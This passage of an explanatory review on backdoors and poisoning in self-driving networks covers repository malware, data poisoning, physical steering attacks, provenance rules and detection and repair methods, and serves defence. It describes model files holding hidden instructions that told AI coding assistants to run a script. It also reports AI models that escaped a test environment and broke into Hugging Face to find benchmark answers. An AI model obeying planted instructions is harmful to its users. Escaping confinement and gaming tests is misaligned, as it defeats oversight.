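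However, this test placed strict limits on the attacker. Every poisoned image had to keep its correct label, and no colour value could change by more than 8 steps out of 255, so that a person checking the images would notice nothing. A supplier of driving data can also falsify the steering labels, and the supplier of a finished model can keep training it until the backdoor works.

The low success rates are therefore good evidence about an outsider who slips a few subtly altered images into someone else's dataset, but much weaker evidence about a malicious supplier. The results also varied with the image collection. On a second collection, Bullseye Polytope worked every time when the attacker had the pretrained network, and 44 percent of the time on a network trained from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the attacks posed no practical threat but some recent ones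 deserved concern.

### What people have found in model repositories

Public repositories would be an obvious place for attackers to plant behaviours in downloadable models. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that Hugging Face hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, with thousands more added every day. They examined about 45,000 repositories across five model-sharing sites that came with their own code. Some models can't run without such code, and a user who agrees to load it runs a stranger's program on their own computer.

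In May 2026 attackers took advantage of this trust with a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds personal information in text. They copied the real model's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the download count. Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script.

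In July an intruder broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in its data-processing software and ran code on one of its machines. The intruder then collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models or datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's AI models, which had escaped from a restricted test environment and were looking for the answers to a benchmark.

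Someone who wanted to replace Alpamayo's weights on Hugging Face with an altered copy could start with a break-in like this one, but the company did not report that the stolen keys would have allowed this.

In November, security researchers at malspark carried out the most thorough search, scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reported that they found five malicious models, about one in 650,000, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were language models. Two contained a Windows program, attached after the weights, for spying on and remotely controlling a computer. They also contained instructions that made the model tell users to run a command that would start the program. The other three contained hidden instructions for AI coding assistants to download and run a script.

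In the May and November cases, the attackers used malicious code or written instructions, and mostly tried to steal passwords and cryptocurrency or take control of people's computers. None of the three incidents involved driving behaviour planted in a model's weights. This fits the sceptics' view well, because attackers can profit from stolen passwords but usually not from making a stranger's car swerve.

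The July intrusion gives the sceptics less support, because their argument depends on what an attack costs. The AI models carried out more than 17,000 actions in under a week, and Hugging Face concluded that such tools make long, complicated attacks cheaper. The sceptics wrote their main papers in 2021 and 2022, when this kind of work took skilled people much longer.

### Why a clean scan is weak evidence

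Malware scanners look for harmful code, and the November scan looked for suspicious instructions and for extra data attached to model files. Neither would find a backdoor in the weights. The malspark researchers also released a tool that removes the harmful parts of a file but leaves the weights identical, so any backdoor in them would remain.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little a clean scan can tell a buyer here. Let $B$ mean that a model has a backdoor in its weights. After a clean scan, the odds of a backdoor are

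$$\frac{P(B\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{not }B\mid\text{clean})}=\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid B)}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{not }B)}\times\frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not }B)}.$$

A scanner that ignores the weights is just as likely to pass a backdoored model as a clean one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds that the model is backdoored. A buyer who put those odds at one to 10,000 before the scan should still put them there afterwards, even if the scan covers three million models.

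The lack of confirmed cases on the road is somewhat better evidence. If a trigger caused a single crash, investigators might well attribute it to an ordinary network error. A backdoor that caused many crashes near the same kind of sign would be harder to miss. The lack of cases is therefore evidence against widespread use of such backdoors, but hardly any evidence against one that an attacker has planted and not yet used.

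### Poisoning the web for $60

The sceptics' argument about cost also proved weaker for some kinds of training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could cheaply control part of several very large image collections. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both this paper and the sceptical one.

Image collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with a caption for each image. Users must download the images from the original websites, some of which no longer exist. An attacker can buy an expired domain name and serve different images from the same addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images.

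Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and, without serving any poisoned images, counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also tested poisoning on a private copy of the data. Replacing 1,000 images made a model mislabel a chosen image 60 percent of the time, even though the attacker in this test could not change captions.

They then looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching two collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only match was a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements. In slides about the work, Carlini (2023) agreed with the sceptics that about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning had been followed by almost no "real" attacks. He blamed this partly on researchers who study how much damage an attack could do without asking whether anyone could carry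 it out.

PilotNet would not be exposed to this attack, because NVIDIA recorded the training images itself. A vision-language-action model might be exposed through the general images used to train its vision-language part. But Carlini and colleagues tested how a model labels images, not how it steers. Their experiment shows that getting poisoned images into training data can be affordable, but an attacker would also need to complete other steps.

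### Steering a car from outside

An attacker may not need to tamper with the training data or the weights. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) described JackZebra, a system that diverts a self-driving car with images on a screen at the back of the vehicle in front. The attacker aims to bring the car to a different destination while it seems to drive normally.

In a driving simulator, the attack diverted each of two published driving models to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. It was less reliable on longer routes. Across the two models, it succeeded on 25 of 26 attempts with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. In a smaller test, the diverted cars ran no red lights but failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs.

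The physical test was much more modest, using a small model car indoors and a phone as the screen on the car ahead. Changing the picture on the phone made the car behind steer left or right when it should have gone straight. This shows that the effect can occur with a real camera, but not that the attack would work on a full-size car in traffic.

JackZebra supports the sceptics' claim that an attacker does not need to compromise the supply chain. But the attack requires a specially equipped vehicle, carefully prepared images and a driver willing to stay in front of the victim, so it is hardly the crude, cheap method they expect. Apruzzese and colleagues mention a simpler example, in which researchers made real cars stop by showing them flat "phantom" images of people. The researchers did not need to make the network misread anything, because the cars were designed to stop for people.

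Both methods affect cars only while the attacker's equipment is in front of them. A backdoor in a widely used model could affect cars in many places at once, without the attacker being near any of them. Outside attacks are therefore a good substitute for a backdoor when the target is one passenger, but not when it is a whole fleet.

Published weights make attacks like JackZebra easier because the attacker can prepare and test the images on an exact copy of the network without going near the car. In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the car's weights or a similar model. Apruzzese and colleagues had already warned that releasing a system openly is increasingly dangerous for this reason, using the open driver-assistance program openpilot as an example.

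If a carmaker fine-tunes or distills a public model and keeps the result secret, the attacker no longer has an exact copy of the network in the car but still has a similar one. Sun and colleagues made attack images using one version of a driving model and tested them on two others with a somewhat different design, one of which had been trained further. On four simulated routes, one of these versions followed the attacker's route to the end every time, and the other followed 79 to 100 percent of it. Keeping the final weights secret may still help, but four routes are too few to tell how much.

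## The view that only models and data of known origin should be used

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to get weights, data, labels or code into the network. People who hold this view accept that tests may miss the backdoor, so they want developers to take these only from suppliers they can identify and have reason to trust.

Suppose that $n$ parties have the chance to alter a network and that each does so with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

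$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is one in 1,000, the chance is 4.9 percent with fifty parties and 1 percent with ten. These numbers are invented and only illustrative. The technical controls mostly lower $n$, by shutting out strangers who could alter a file on its way to the buyer. Lowering $q$ means choosing honest suppliers, which cryptography can't do.

### From the publisher to the car

A carmaker might download Alpamayo 1, fine-tune it on its own recordings, distill it into a smaller network and install that network in its cars. It can start by checking the download with a cryptographic hash. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. Alpamayo 1 takes up about 21 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but changing one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same hash.

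If the hash of the download matches the one NVIDIA published, the carmaker has the file NVIDIA hashed. But someone who can replace the weights on a website can often replace the hash beside them too, so a match doesn't prove who released the file.

A digital signature, the same tool that Goldwasser and colleagues used to build a backdoor, does prove it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described a standard format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The publisher hashes every file in a release and signs the whole list, called a manifest:

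$$m=\bigl(H(d_1),\dots,H(d_k)\bigr),\qquad \sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m).$$

Here $d_1,\dots,d_k$ are the files, $H$ is the hash function and $sk$ is the publisher's private key. The carmaker checks the signature $\sigma$ with the publisher's public key, hashes the files on its own disk and compares each hash with the list. If the signature is valid and every hash matches, whoever holds the private key signed exactly these files.

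A signed list of a model's files would protect a buyer if an intruder in a repository, like the one at Hugging Face in July, swapped the model's weights, because the intruder would not have the publisher's key to sign a new list. But it protects only the files on the list. NVIDIA distributes the code that loads Alpamayo separately, so a change to the part that resizes camera images would go unnoticed unless someone signed that code as well.

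A valid signature also gives no protection if the buyer accepts signatures from anyone, since the makers of a fake model can sign it with their own key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, therefore recommends that buyers check the signer's identity against a list of trusted publishers before they check the files. It also recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between.

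To learn how NVIDIA made Alpamayo 1, the carmaker would need a signed record of the training data and steps. Such a record has the form "model X came from process P with inputs I, according to A". It could include a hash for each recording, the source of the labels and the exact training code. Google (2023) proposed adapting SLSA, a specification for describing how software was built, to machine learning. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still listed training-data sources among the planned additions to the signing format.

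The signature on such a record proves that A made the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the statement is true. A dishonest supplier can train on poisoned images and sign a list that leaves them out. A buyer could try to check the list by repeating the training, which takes less than a day for KE:SAI's small network. But tiny differences in rounding and in the order of calculations usually lead to different weights, so the two hashes won't match even if the supplier was honest. The buyer would have to compare how the two networks drive, and that comparison is unlikely to include the trigger.

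When the carmaker distills Alpamayo, it creates new weights, and no hash connects them to the original. A bill of materials, which lists a product's components and their suppliers, can record the connection. A version for AI would name the exact Alpamayo release, the carmaker's recordings, the labelling contractor and any model that scored or selected training examples. If someone later found a backdoor in that release, the carmaker could look up which of its cars run a network derived from it. However, the list may omit components, and listing a component doesn't make it safe.

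Finally, the carmaker signs its own network, and the car checks the signature just before loading the network. This stops the car from loading a file that someone swapped in storage, but it would not stop the attack by Costales and colleagues, who overwrote the weights in memory while the program was running.

Checking where a model or dataset came from doesn't show what steering commands the network will give. A supplier can sign a claim about a model's test score, but the score comes from a finite set of tests. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness. Even a complete set of valid signatures therefore doesn't help the carmaker prove that the network gives a safe command for every image.

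### Guidance on training data

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends similar tools for datasets. It says developers should record every change in a signed log that nobody can edit afterwards, and whoever changes the data should sign the new version. Someone who permanently crops or flips an image should store the result as a new entry. If PilotNet's team had followed this advice, every shifted or rotated image it stored would have had its own entry, along with its artificial steering command.

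The agencies also want publishers of web-based image collections to attach a hash to each image, so that users can discard any that have changed. This would block the $60 attack that Carlini and colleagues described, because the new owner of an expired domain can't make a different image with the old hash. However, users would also lose images that someone has merely resized.

The NSA and its partners advise buyers of other companies' models to seek a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. They describe filtering data as a best-effort task for which they have no precise method to prescribe. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

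### How often developers check

Signing has spread fastest among the companies that helped design it. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also adopted the format. A buyer who gets Alpamayo from Hugging Face would have to check separately whether it is signed.

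Developers who download models seem to do much less to check where they came from. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them, or 22 percent, in 5,040 projects. They also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 program files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of the model's origin, and some developers had switched on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

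The figures overstate the danger in some ways. The most frequently used flagged model was one that Hugging Face made for software tests. The method also finds only common patterns, so it could have missed a few careful developers. The flags cover files that can run code when someone opens them, suspicious changes to a network's structure and unsafe operations while the network runs, but not backdoors made of ordinary trained weights, which are the main worry for steering.

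The study is more useful for showing how models derive from one another. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones, which had about 23,000 downloads in total. Only 43 of the 419 were flagged. The database had not scanned most of the 24 derived models in one family, and developers had switched only four of the 24 to a safer file format. A warning about a model therefore often fails to reach people who use models derived from it.

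Nguyen and colleagues traced these families through tags in which developers name the model they started from. Models without the tag weren't counted, so the real number of descendants is probably higher.

### What the rules for vehicles cover

UN Regulation 155, which the EU, Japan and other countries apply, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a new type of vehicle. A carmaker must show the approval authority that it manages cyber risks throughout the vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. The regulation's list of threats includes hardware or software engineered to enable an attack. A backdoored steering network fits that description, although model weights and training data are not on the list by name.

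Carmakers often use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) to help meet the regulation. It requires them to assess a supplier's ability to do secure work and to agree on who is responsible for what. A developer who uses an off-the-shelf component, which presumably includes a model downloaded from a public website, must gather enough information to judge whether it meets the security requirements. The standard has no specific requirements for weights or training data either, so an assessor may ask about a downloaded model but has no prescribed test for hidden behaviour.

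The United States has a narrower rule based on where software comes from. It bans carmakers from knowingly importing or selling cars whose communication or automated driving software comes from companies tied to China or Russia. In *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that both countries can force companies under their jurisdiction to cooperate with intelligence services, which could then steal data from connected cars or control them remotely. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a hardware ban follows with model year 2030.

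Many steering networks fall outside the rule. It exempts vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), including heavy trucks. It also defines an automated driving system as one that can do all the driving for a sustained period. BIS had considered including driver-assistance systems, which need human supervision, but dropped them from its proposal.

For cars that do fall under the rule, it is unclear whether the rule covers model weights. Its text, in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), applies to "software-based components" that the car's main processors execute and that directly enable automated driving. The definition mentions neither model weights nor training data. A network can't steer without its weights, so regulators could reasonably treat them as part of the software. Training data never runs in the car, so the most natural reading excludes it.

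The exemption for open-source software raises a similar problem. It requires human-readable source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute, and a model's weights are billions of numbers, which are hardly human-readable. Even software that qualifies loses the exemption if a company modifies it for its own products and doesn't share the result, as a carmaker does when it fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights secret.

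Carmakers must certify that they have investigated their suppliers, normally at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. Their records must identify the author, date, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition to the software. A software update alone doesn't require a new declaration, according to the eCFR. A carmaker can therefore replace its steering network during the year without telling BIS, as long as the declared sources remain accurate.

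The rule was already causing trouble for American companies by mid-2026. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reported that Ford had asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China.

Congress may soon go further. On 3 December, four lawmakers from both parties announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). National Herald's *US lawmakers agree on bill to ban China-linked vehicles from 2027* reported that, from 1 January 2027, the bill would ban vehicles designed or built mainly in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. It would also restrict connected-vehicle software from model year 2027. Both chambers still have to pass the bill. Dautermann (2026), in *Foley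 Automotive Update*, expected the House to vote in the week of 7 December.

### Hidden ancestors

Critics object that developers often can't tell where a model came from. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) points out that people can falsify a model's documentation, or describe a modified copy as a model they trained from scratch. Country labels are no more reliable, because a model released in one country may be derived from a model made in another. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* estimates that about 40 percent of new derived models on Hugging Face start from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba.

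Alpamayo 1, for example, has a vision-language part that NVIDIA built from its own Cosmos-Reason model, which it had made by training a Qwen model further. If weights count as software under the US rule, that Qwen model would probably be exempt, because the rule exempts components supplied before 17 March 2026 as long as no company under the control of a foreign adversary has altered them since. A driving model built on a version of Qwen supplied after that date could not use this exemption.

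Supporters answer that a model's weights contain evidence of its history. Cisco's free tool compares two models' structure and then, if necessary, patterns in their weights that usually survive fine-tuning. Researchers at the nonprofit Unemployment Labs recovered traces of the random values that models had before training. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reported that these traces revealed which kind of chip each developer had used. The method was correct for all 24 models whose developers had already disclosed their hardware.

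These tools can expose a false claim about a model's ancestry, but they would probably not link a distilled network to its teacher, because the smaller network starts with its own weights. They also can't show whether the ancestor had a backdoor.

### Nationality and trust

Other critics accept that developers can trace some models but consider nationality a poor guide to safety. A dishonest employee in California can poison a dataset as easily as one in Shanghai, and the US rule doesn't treat software as Chinese just because a Chinese citizen worked on it. Lawmakers also have to decide how much foreign ownership makes a carmaker foreign. According to Dautermann, they negotiated over that definition with groups representing Mercedes, which is nearly 20 percent Chinese-owned.

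BIS replies that a government may be able to compel a supplier that would otherwise behave honestly. This argument is strongest for software that communicates with its maker, because the maker can then steal data or send commands. It is weaker for a file of weights that a carmaker runs on its own computers. But a backdoor is most useful to someone who wants to harm a whole fleet, and a hostile state more plausibly wants that than an ordinary criminal does. A model's country of origin may therefore justify examining it more closely, though a model from a friendly country still needs the same checks.

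A trusted supplier may have used poisoned data without knowing it. Of the objections to this view, this is the one that signatures and origin rules can do least about. If an attacker puts a sticker beside a road while a reputable company is recording there, the images will still be genuine and their hashes correct. If a contractor shifts the labelled lane centre near a certain sign, the company will sign the altered labels in good faith.

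Supporters reply that good records at least let the company trace the bad data, remove it and retrain every model that used it. A known supplier also has contracts and a reputation to lose. Both advantages depend on somebody discovering the bad data, and nobody has a reason to look for a backdoor that the attacker has not yet used. A supplier could truthfully certify, as the NSA and its partners recommend, that its data contained no known compromised material, because nobody had found the sticker.

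## The view that an untrusted model can be inspected and cleaned

A network that learns to react to an attacker's sticker must end up with different weights than it would have learned from clean data, even if nobody notices the sticker in the recordings. People who hold this view therefore want to examine the finished network, whoever made it, and repair it if they find a backdoor.

A buyer with open weights can use gradients, just as an attacker can, to search for a trigger that no test included. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can escape every feasible test, but their proof doesn't rule out this kind of search in an ordinary trained steering network.

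### Reconstructing the trigger

Most detection methods of this kind were designed for classifiers. A tester picks one class and searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign that class to every image, then repeats the search for every other class. In a network without a backdoor, it should take a large change to make every traffic sign register as a "stop" sign. A backdoor makes a smaller change sufficient, so a class that needs an unusually small change is suspect.

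Neural Cleanse, a well-known version from 2019, looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that determines where the pattern covers the image. For class $t$ and clean images $x_1,\dots,x_N$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\bigl(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot\Delta),\,t\bigr)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1.$$

The first term is small when the altered images are all classified as $t$, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the picture. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Suppose a classifier distinguishes 43 kinds of traffic sign. If 42 of the searches end with masks of about 400 pixels and the search for "speed limit 80" ends with a mask of 16 pixels, the tester has probably found a backdoor and roughly what its trigger looks like.

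IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested such methods in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Teams received networks and had to identify those with backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, calls trigger reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach. The report scores detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In the first four image-classification rounds, a team led from Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.92. Another team scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds, so performance depends heavily on how well the search is done.

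The search also becomes slower as the number of possible outputs grows. An object detector draws many boxes on an image and labels each one, so a tester must consider combinations of boxes and labels. In one TrojAI round, existing scanners averaged 50 hours per network, while the limit was 10 minutes. The Purdue team cut this to a few hundred seconds by trying all the boxes briefly and then continuing with only the most promising.

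### Why steering has no list of classes

PilotNet outputs a curvature, such as 0.005, from a continuous range. A tester could divide the range from −0.05 to 0.05 into steps of 0.001 and run one search for each of the 101 values, which is slow but possible. Doing the same for a whole path is infeasible. Alpamayo 1 produces 64 waypoints, and allowing just ten curvatures at each gives $10^{64}$ paths, before counting different accelerations.

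Even for a single steering value, the results would be hard to interpret. A steering network's output should change smoothly, for example from 0.004 to 0.005 as the road bends a little more, so a small change to the image can produce a nearby command even in a network that has not been tampered with. A classifier switches between separate classes, and the tester can look for one that stands out, but a steering network has no such classes to compare.

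Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks*, adapted Neural Cleanse to search for the attacker's target at the same time as the trigger, and tested it on networks that estimate where a person is looking. Its AUC across four kinds of attack was 0.379, worse than guessing. For one of the attacks it was 0.005, meaning the method nearly always rated clean networks as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

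### DRMGuard looks for identical outputs

Du and colleagues' own method, DRMGuard, searches for a small change that, when applied to any image, makes the network give nearly the same output. If a backdoor sends every image with the trigger to one target, the trigger is such a change. The defender doesn't need to know the target, because the search doesn't specify what the shared output should be.

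DRMGuard also measures what happens just before the network's last layer. At that point the network has turned the image into a list of numbers $h$, and the last layer computes each output as

$$w_j\cdot h+b_j=\|w_j\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha_j+b_j.$$

Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are fixed weights, $\|h\|$ is the length of $h$, and $\alpha_j$ is the angle between $h$ and $w_j$. An activation function may follow. On ordinary images the angle varies a lot, because people look in different directions. When the team added the triggers, the variance of the angles fell to between 0.02 and 8 percent of its usual value in all eight combinations of four attacks and two datasets. The length $\|h\|$ was less reliable, and in two cases it varied more with the trigger than without.

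A second, smaller network then learns to alter the images. If $x_i'$ is the altered version of $x_i$ and the suspect network has $d$ outputs, the training minimises

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}_i\bigl(f_j(x_i')\bigr)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i'-x_i\|_1+\lambda_2\,r.$$

The first term is the variance of the outputs, the second is the size of the change, and $r$ is the variance of the angles for the altered images divided by the variance for the originals. DRMGuard reports a backdoor if the average change is less than 3 percent of the total pixel value of the largest clean image.

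At first the search smudged the eyes, which was easier than finding the trigger and made the network give similar outputs for everyone because it could no longer detect gaze direction. The team therefore restricted changes to the pixels that most affected the output. Without this restriction, or without the angle term $r$, DRMGuard reported a backdoor in all 20 test networks, ten of which were clean.

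With both in place, DRMGuard correctly classified 95 percent of the networks on the main gaze dataset for each of the four attacks, finding all ten backdoored networks and wrongly flagging one of ten clean ones. The team also tested it against one of the attacks on three other datasets. Its accuracy was 100 and 85 percent on two datasets of head positions, and 70 percent on a second gaze dataset, where it missed two backdoored networks and wrongly flagged four clean ones.

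### SecureGaze and the cost of false alarms

*SecureGaze* (Du, Jia and Liu, 2025) applied essentially the same method to more networks, 200 with backdoors and 40 without. The method detected 199 of the 200 and wrongly flagged 5 of the 40. Its accuracy, averaged over five attacks, was 92.5 percent on one gaze dataset and 94.5 percent on the other. It also correctly classified all 120 networks on three further datasets, one of gaze and two of head positions. Reconstructing a trigger took an average of 12 minutes on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

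These results make a clean scan much more informative than a malware scan that ignores the weights. Suppose a buyer starts with odds of one to 10,000 that a model has a backdoor. On the main test's figures, a clean result multiplies those odds by

$$\frac{1/200}{35/40}\approx 0.006,$$

which brings them down to about one to 1.75 million. An alarm multiplies them by $(199/200)/(5/40)\approx 8$, which raises them only to about one to 1,250. Most alarms would therefore be false, and the buyer would need another way to investigate them. The first calculation rests on a single missed backdoor and on attacks similar to those in the test, so the true benefit of a clean result could be much smaller.

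### From faces to roads

Neither DRMGuard nor SecureGaze was evaluated on a steering network. The networks they were tested on estimate two angles for a gaze or three for a head position, usually from an image cropped to a face. These outputs are continuous, like steering, so the central idea could well apply to steering networks. The backdoor that Costales and colleagues planted would be a natural first test, because it was meant to produce the same right turn of 0.8 radians on every image with the trigger.

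A different steering backdoor might escape. Both defences assume that the trigger sends all images to one fixed output, but an attacker could instead add 0.005 to whatever command is correct. The car would drift to the right on straight roads and bends alike, and because

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(x)+0.005\bigr)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(x)\bigr),$$

the outputs would vary just as much as before. A search for identical outputs would have no reason to settle on this trigger.

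Ordinary driving data causes another difficulty because cars spend much of their time on nearly straight roads, where the correct curvature is close to zero. If a tester used mostly such images, the outputs would be almost identical even with the images unaltered, and a clean network could look backdoored. The tester would need many images of bends in both directions. Even then, the search might smudge the lane markings, as it smudged the eyes.

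The alarm threshold may be the hardest part to transfer. The team set the 3 percent limit by measuring ten gaze networks it knew were clean, and used 5 percent for head positions. A developer could train ten small PilotNets on trusted data to find a suitable limit for steering. Nobody outside NVIDIA could do the same for Alpamayo, because NVIDIA has not released most of its training data.

### Pruning and retraining

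A buyer who finds a backdoor could discard the model, but training a replacement may be expensive. Many repair methods instead delete some of the network's neurons (the units that make up each layer), which is called pruning. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean images, since a backdoor may depend on neurons that normal inputs rarely activate, and then trains the remaining network on clean data. Another method disturbs the neurons slightly and deletes those that react most.

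Pruning works best when a few neurons carry the backdoor, as they often do in a classifier. A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so a few very active neurons can determine the result regardless of the rest. In a network with continuous outputs, every neuron before the last layer contributes to the final number, so there may be no small group to delete.

The gaze results are consistent with this explanation. With the trigger present, one backdoored network's output was wrong by 15.9 degrees on average. Du and colleagues tried four repairs.

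| Repair | Average error with the trigger, in degrees |
|---|---|
| None | 15.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 16.8 |
| Deleting the most sensitive neurons | 13.1 |
| Retraining on clean images | 4.3 |
| DRMGuard | 3.3 |

DRMGuard adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the network further on both versions. The network learns to give the right answer whether or not the trigger is there. Networks with this backdoor had an average error of about 2.3 degrees on ordinary images, and the repair removed most of the error that the trigger added to this. Retraining on clean images alone worked almost as well, so a buyer's normal fine-tuning might repair the network by accident.

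SecureGaze repaired networks in the same way in about 100 seconds. The paper also tested the repair against a physical trigger, a piece of white tape on the face. Four people looked at the corners of a screen while a webcam recorded them. Before the repair, the tape brought the estimated gaze to within 2 degrees of the attacker's target on average. After the repair, the estimates followed the corners again, even with the tape on. This is better evidence than a test with a digital patch, but the camera was indoors and the people sat still.

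Both of SecureGaze's measures of repair use images with the trigger, so they don't show whether the repaired networks got worse at their normal task. In a car, small errors would matter with or without the trigger. If a repair removed four fifths of a planted curvature of 0.005, the remaining 0.001 would still move a car about 80 centimetres sideways in two seconds at 20 metres per second.

### Repair without a diagnosis

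A buyer could also skip detection and treat every untrusted model as if it had a backdoor. The proofs by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues support this approach when the correct output is close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Nobody has shown that steering from raw pixels meets this condition. The TrojAI teams tried practical methods without such proofs.

One of these methods, from the research institute SRI, corrects the network's activations (its neurons' output values) while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. A second network receives the activations for a new image and for 300 reference images, then replaces the new image's activations with values that should lead to the right answer. It does this for every image, so nobody has to decide first whether the image contains a trigger.

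On TrojAI's image classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to 7 percent and kept accuracy on ordinary images at 96 percent or more. Simple pruning left the attack working 24 percent of the time. It also cut accuracy on ordinary images to 71 percent for backdoored networks and 51 percent for clean ones, so pruning every model as a precaution would have ruined many clean ones.

SRI had to train the correcting network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. A steering version would presumably need a similar collection of steering networks, which would be practical to build for networks the size of PilotNet but not for Alpamayo. The steering version would also have to produce a correct steering value instead of a correct class, and the TrojAI results don't show how accurate that value would be.

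### What TrojAI concluded

Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors is feasible but that removing them completely is still an unsolved scientific problem. Repairs can make a backdoor less effective, but the defender can't be certain it is completely gone. They recommend combining model inspection with careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering while the model runs and continuous monitoring.

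Besides trigger reconstruction, the programme's main method was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the network. It doesn't require a list of possible outputs, so it could apply to steering. It is also fast, but it works best when the tester has similar networks known to be clean or backdoored, and its performance fell sharply on large, complex networks. Another successful method trained several student networks to imitate the suspect one and then looked for statistical differences between them. A carmaker that distills Alpamayo creates a student anyway and might be able to use this idea, though one student may not be enough.

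Methods that worked well on one kind of network often did not work well on another, and teams had to do substantial new work for each type of task. Many detectors were also sensitive to details such as how long the networks had been trained. TrojAI covered image classification, object detection, language, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, but not steering from camera images. It also largely excluded models with more than seven billion weights, and the vision-language part of Alpamayo 1 alone has 8.2 billion.

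Four detectors ranked every language model correctly in a round where each trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time, but when the evaluators tried them on models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was roughly as poor as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker triggers had made little difference. A steering backdoor that worked only one time in five could still cause many crashes across a fleet, so a detector for cars would have to find weak backdoors too. Attackers who know how a detector works can often design a backdoor to evade it.

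Clean networks sometimes set off alarms because they had learned misleading shortcuts. A classifier that has nearly always seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a steering network trained where white fences often line left-hand bends might turn left at any white fence. Reconstruction could find the fence, but it couldn't show whether anyone had planted the behaviour. The origin matters if the buyer wants to accuse the supplier, but a buyer who only wants a safe car would want to fix the behaviour either way, because an attacker could exploit an accidental trigger just as easily.

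### A model with billions of versions

All these scans rely on the network under test being the one that will run in the car. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) studied a type of model called a SuperNet, which can contain up to $10^{19}$ sub-networks that share weights. A car could use a large, accurate sub-network when driving slowly in a storm and a smaller, faster one in sunshine. The team planted a backdoor meant to work in only one chosen sub-network.

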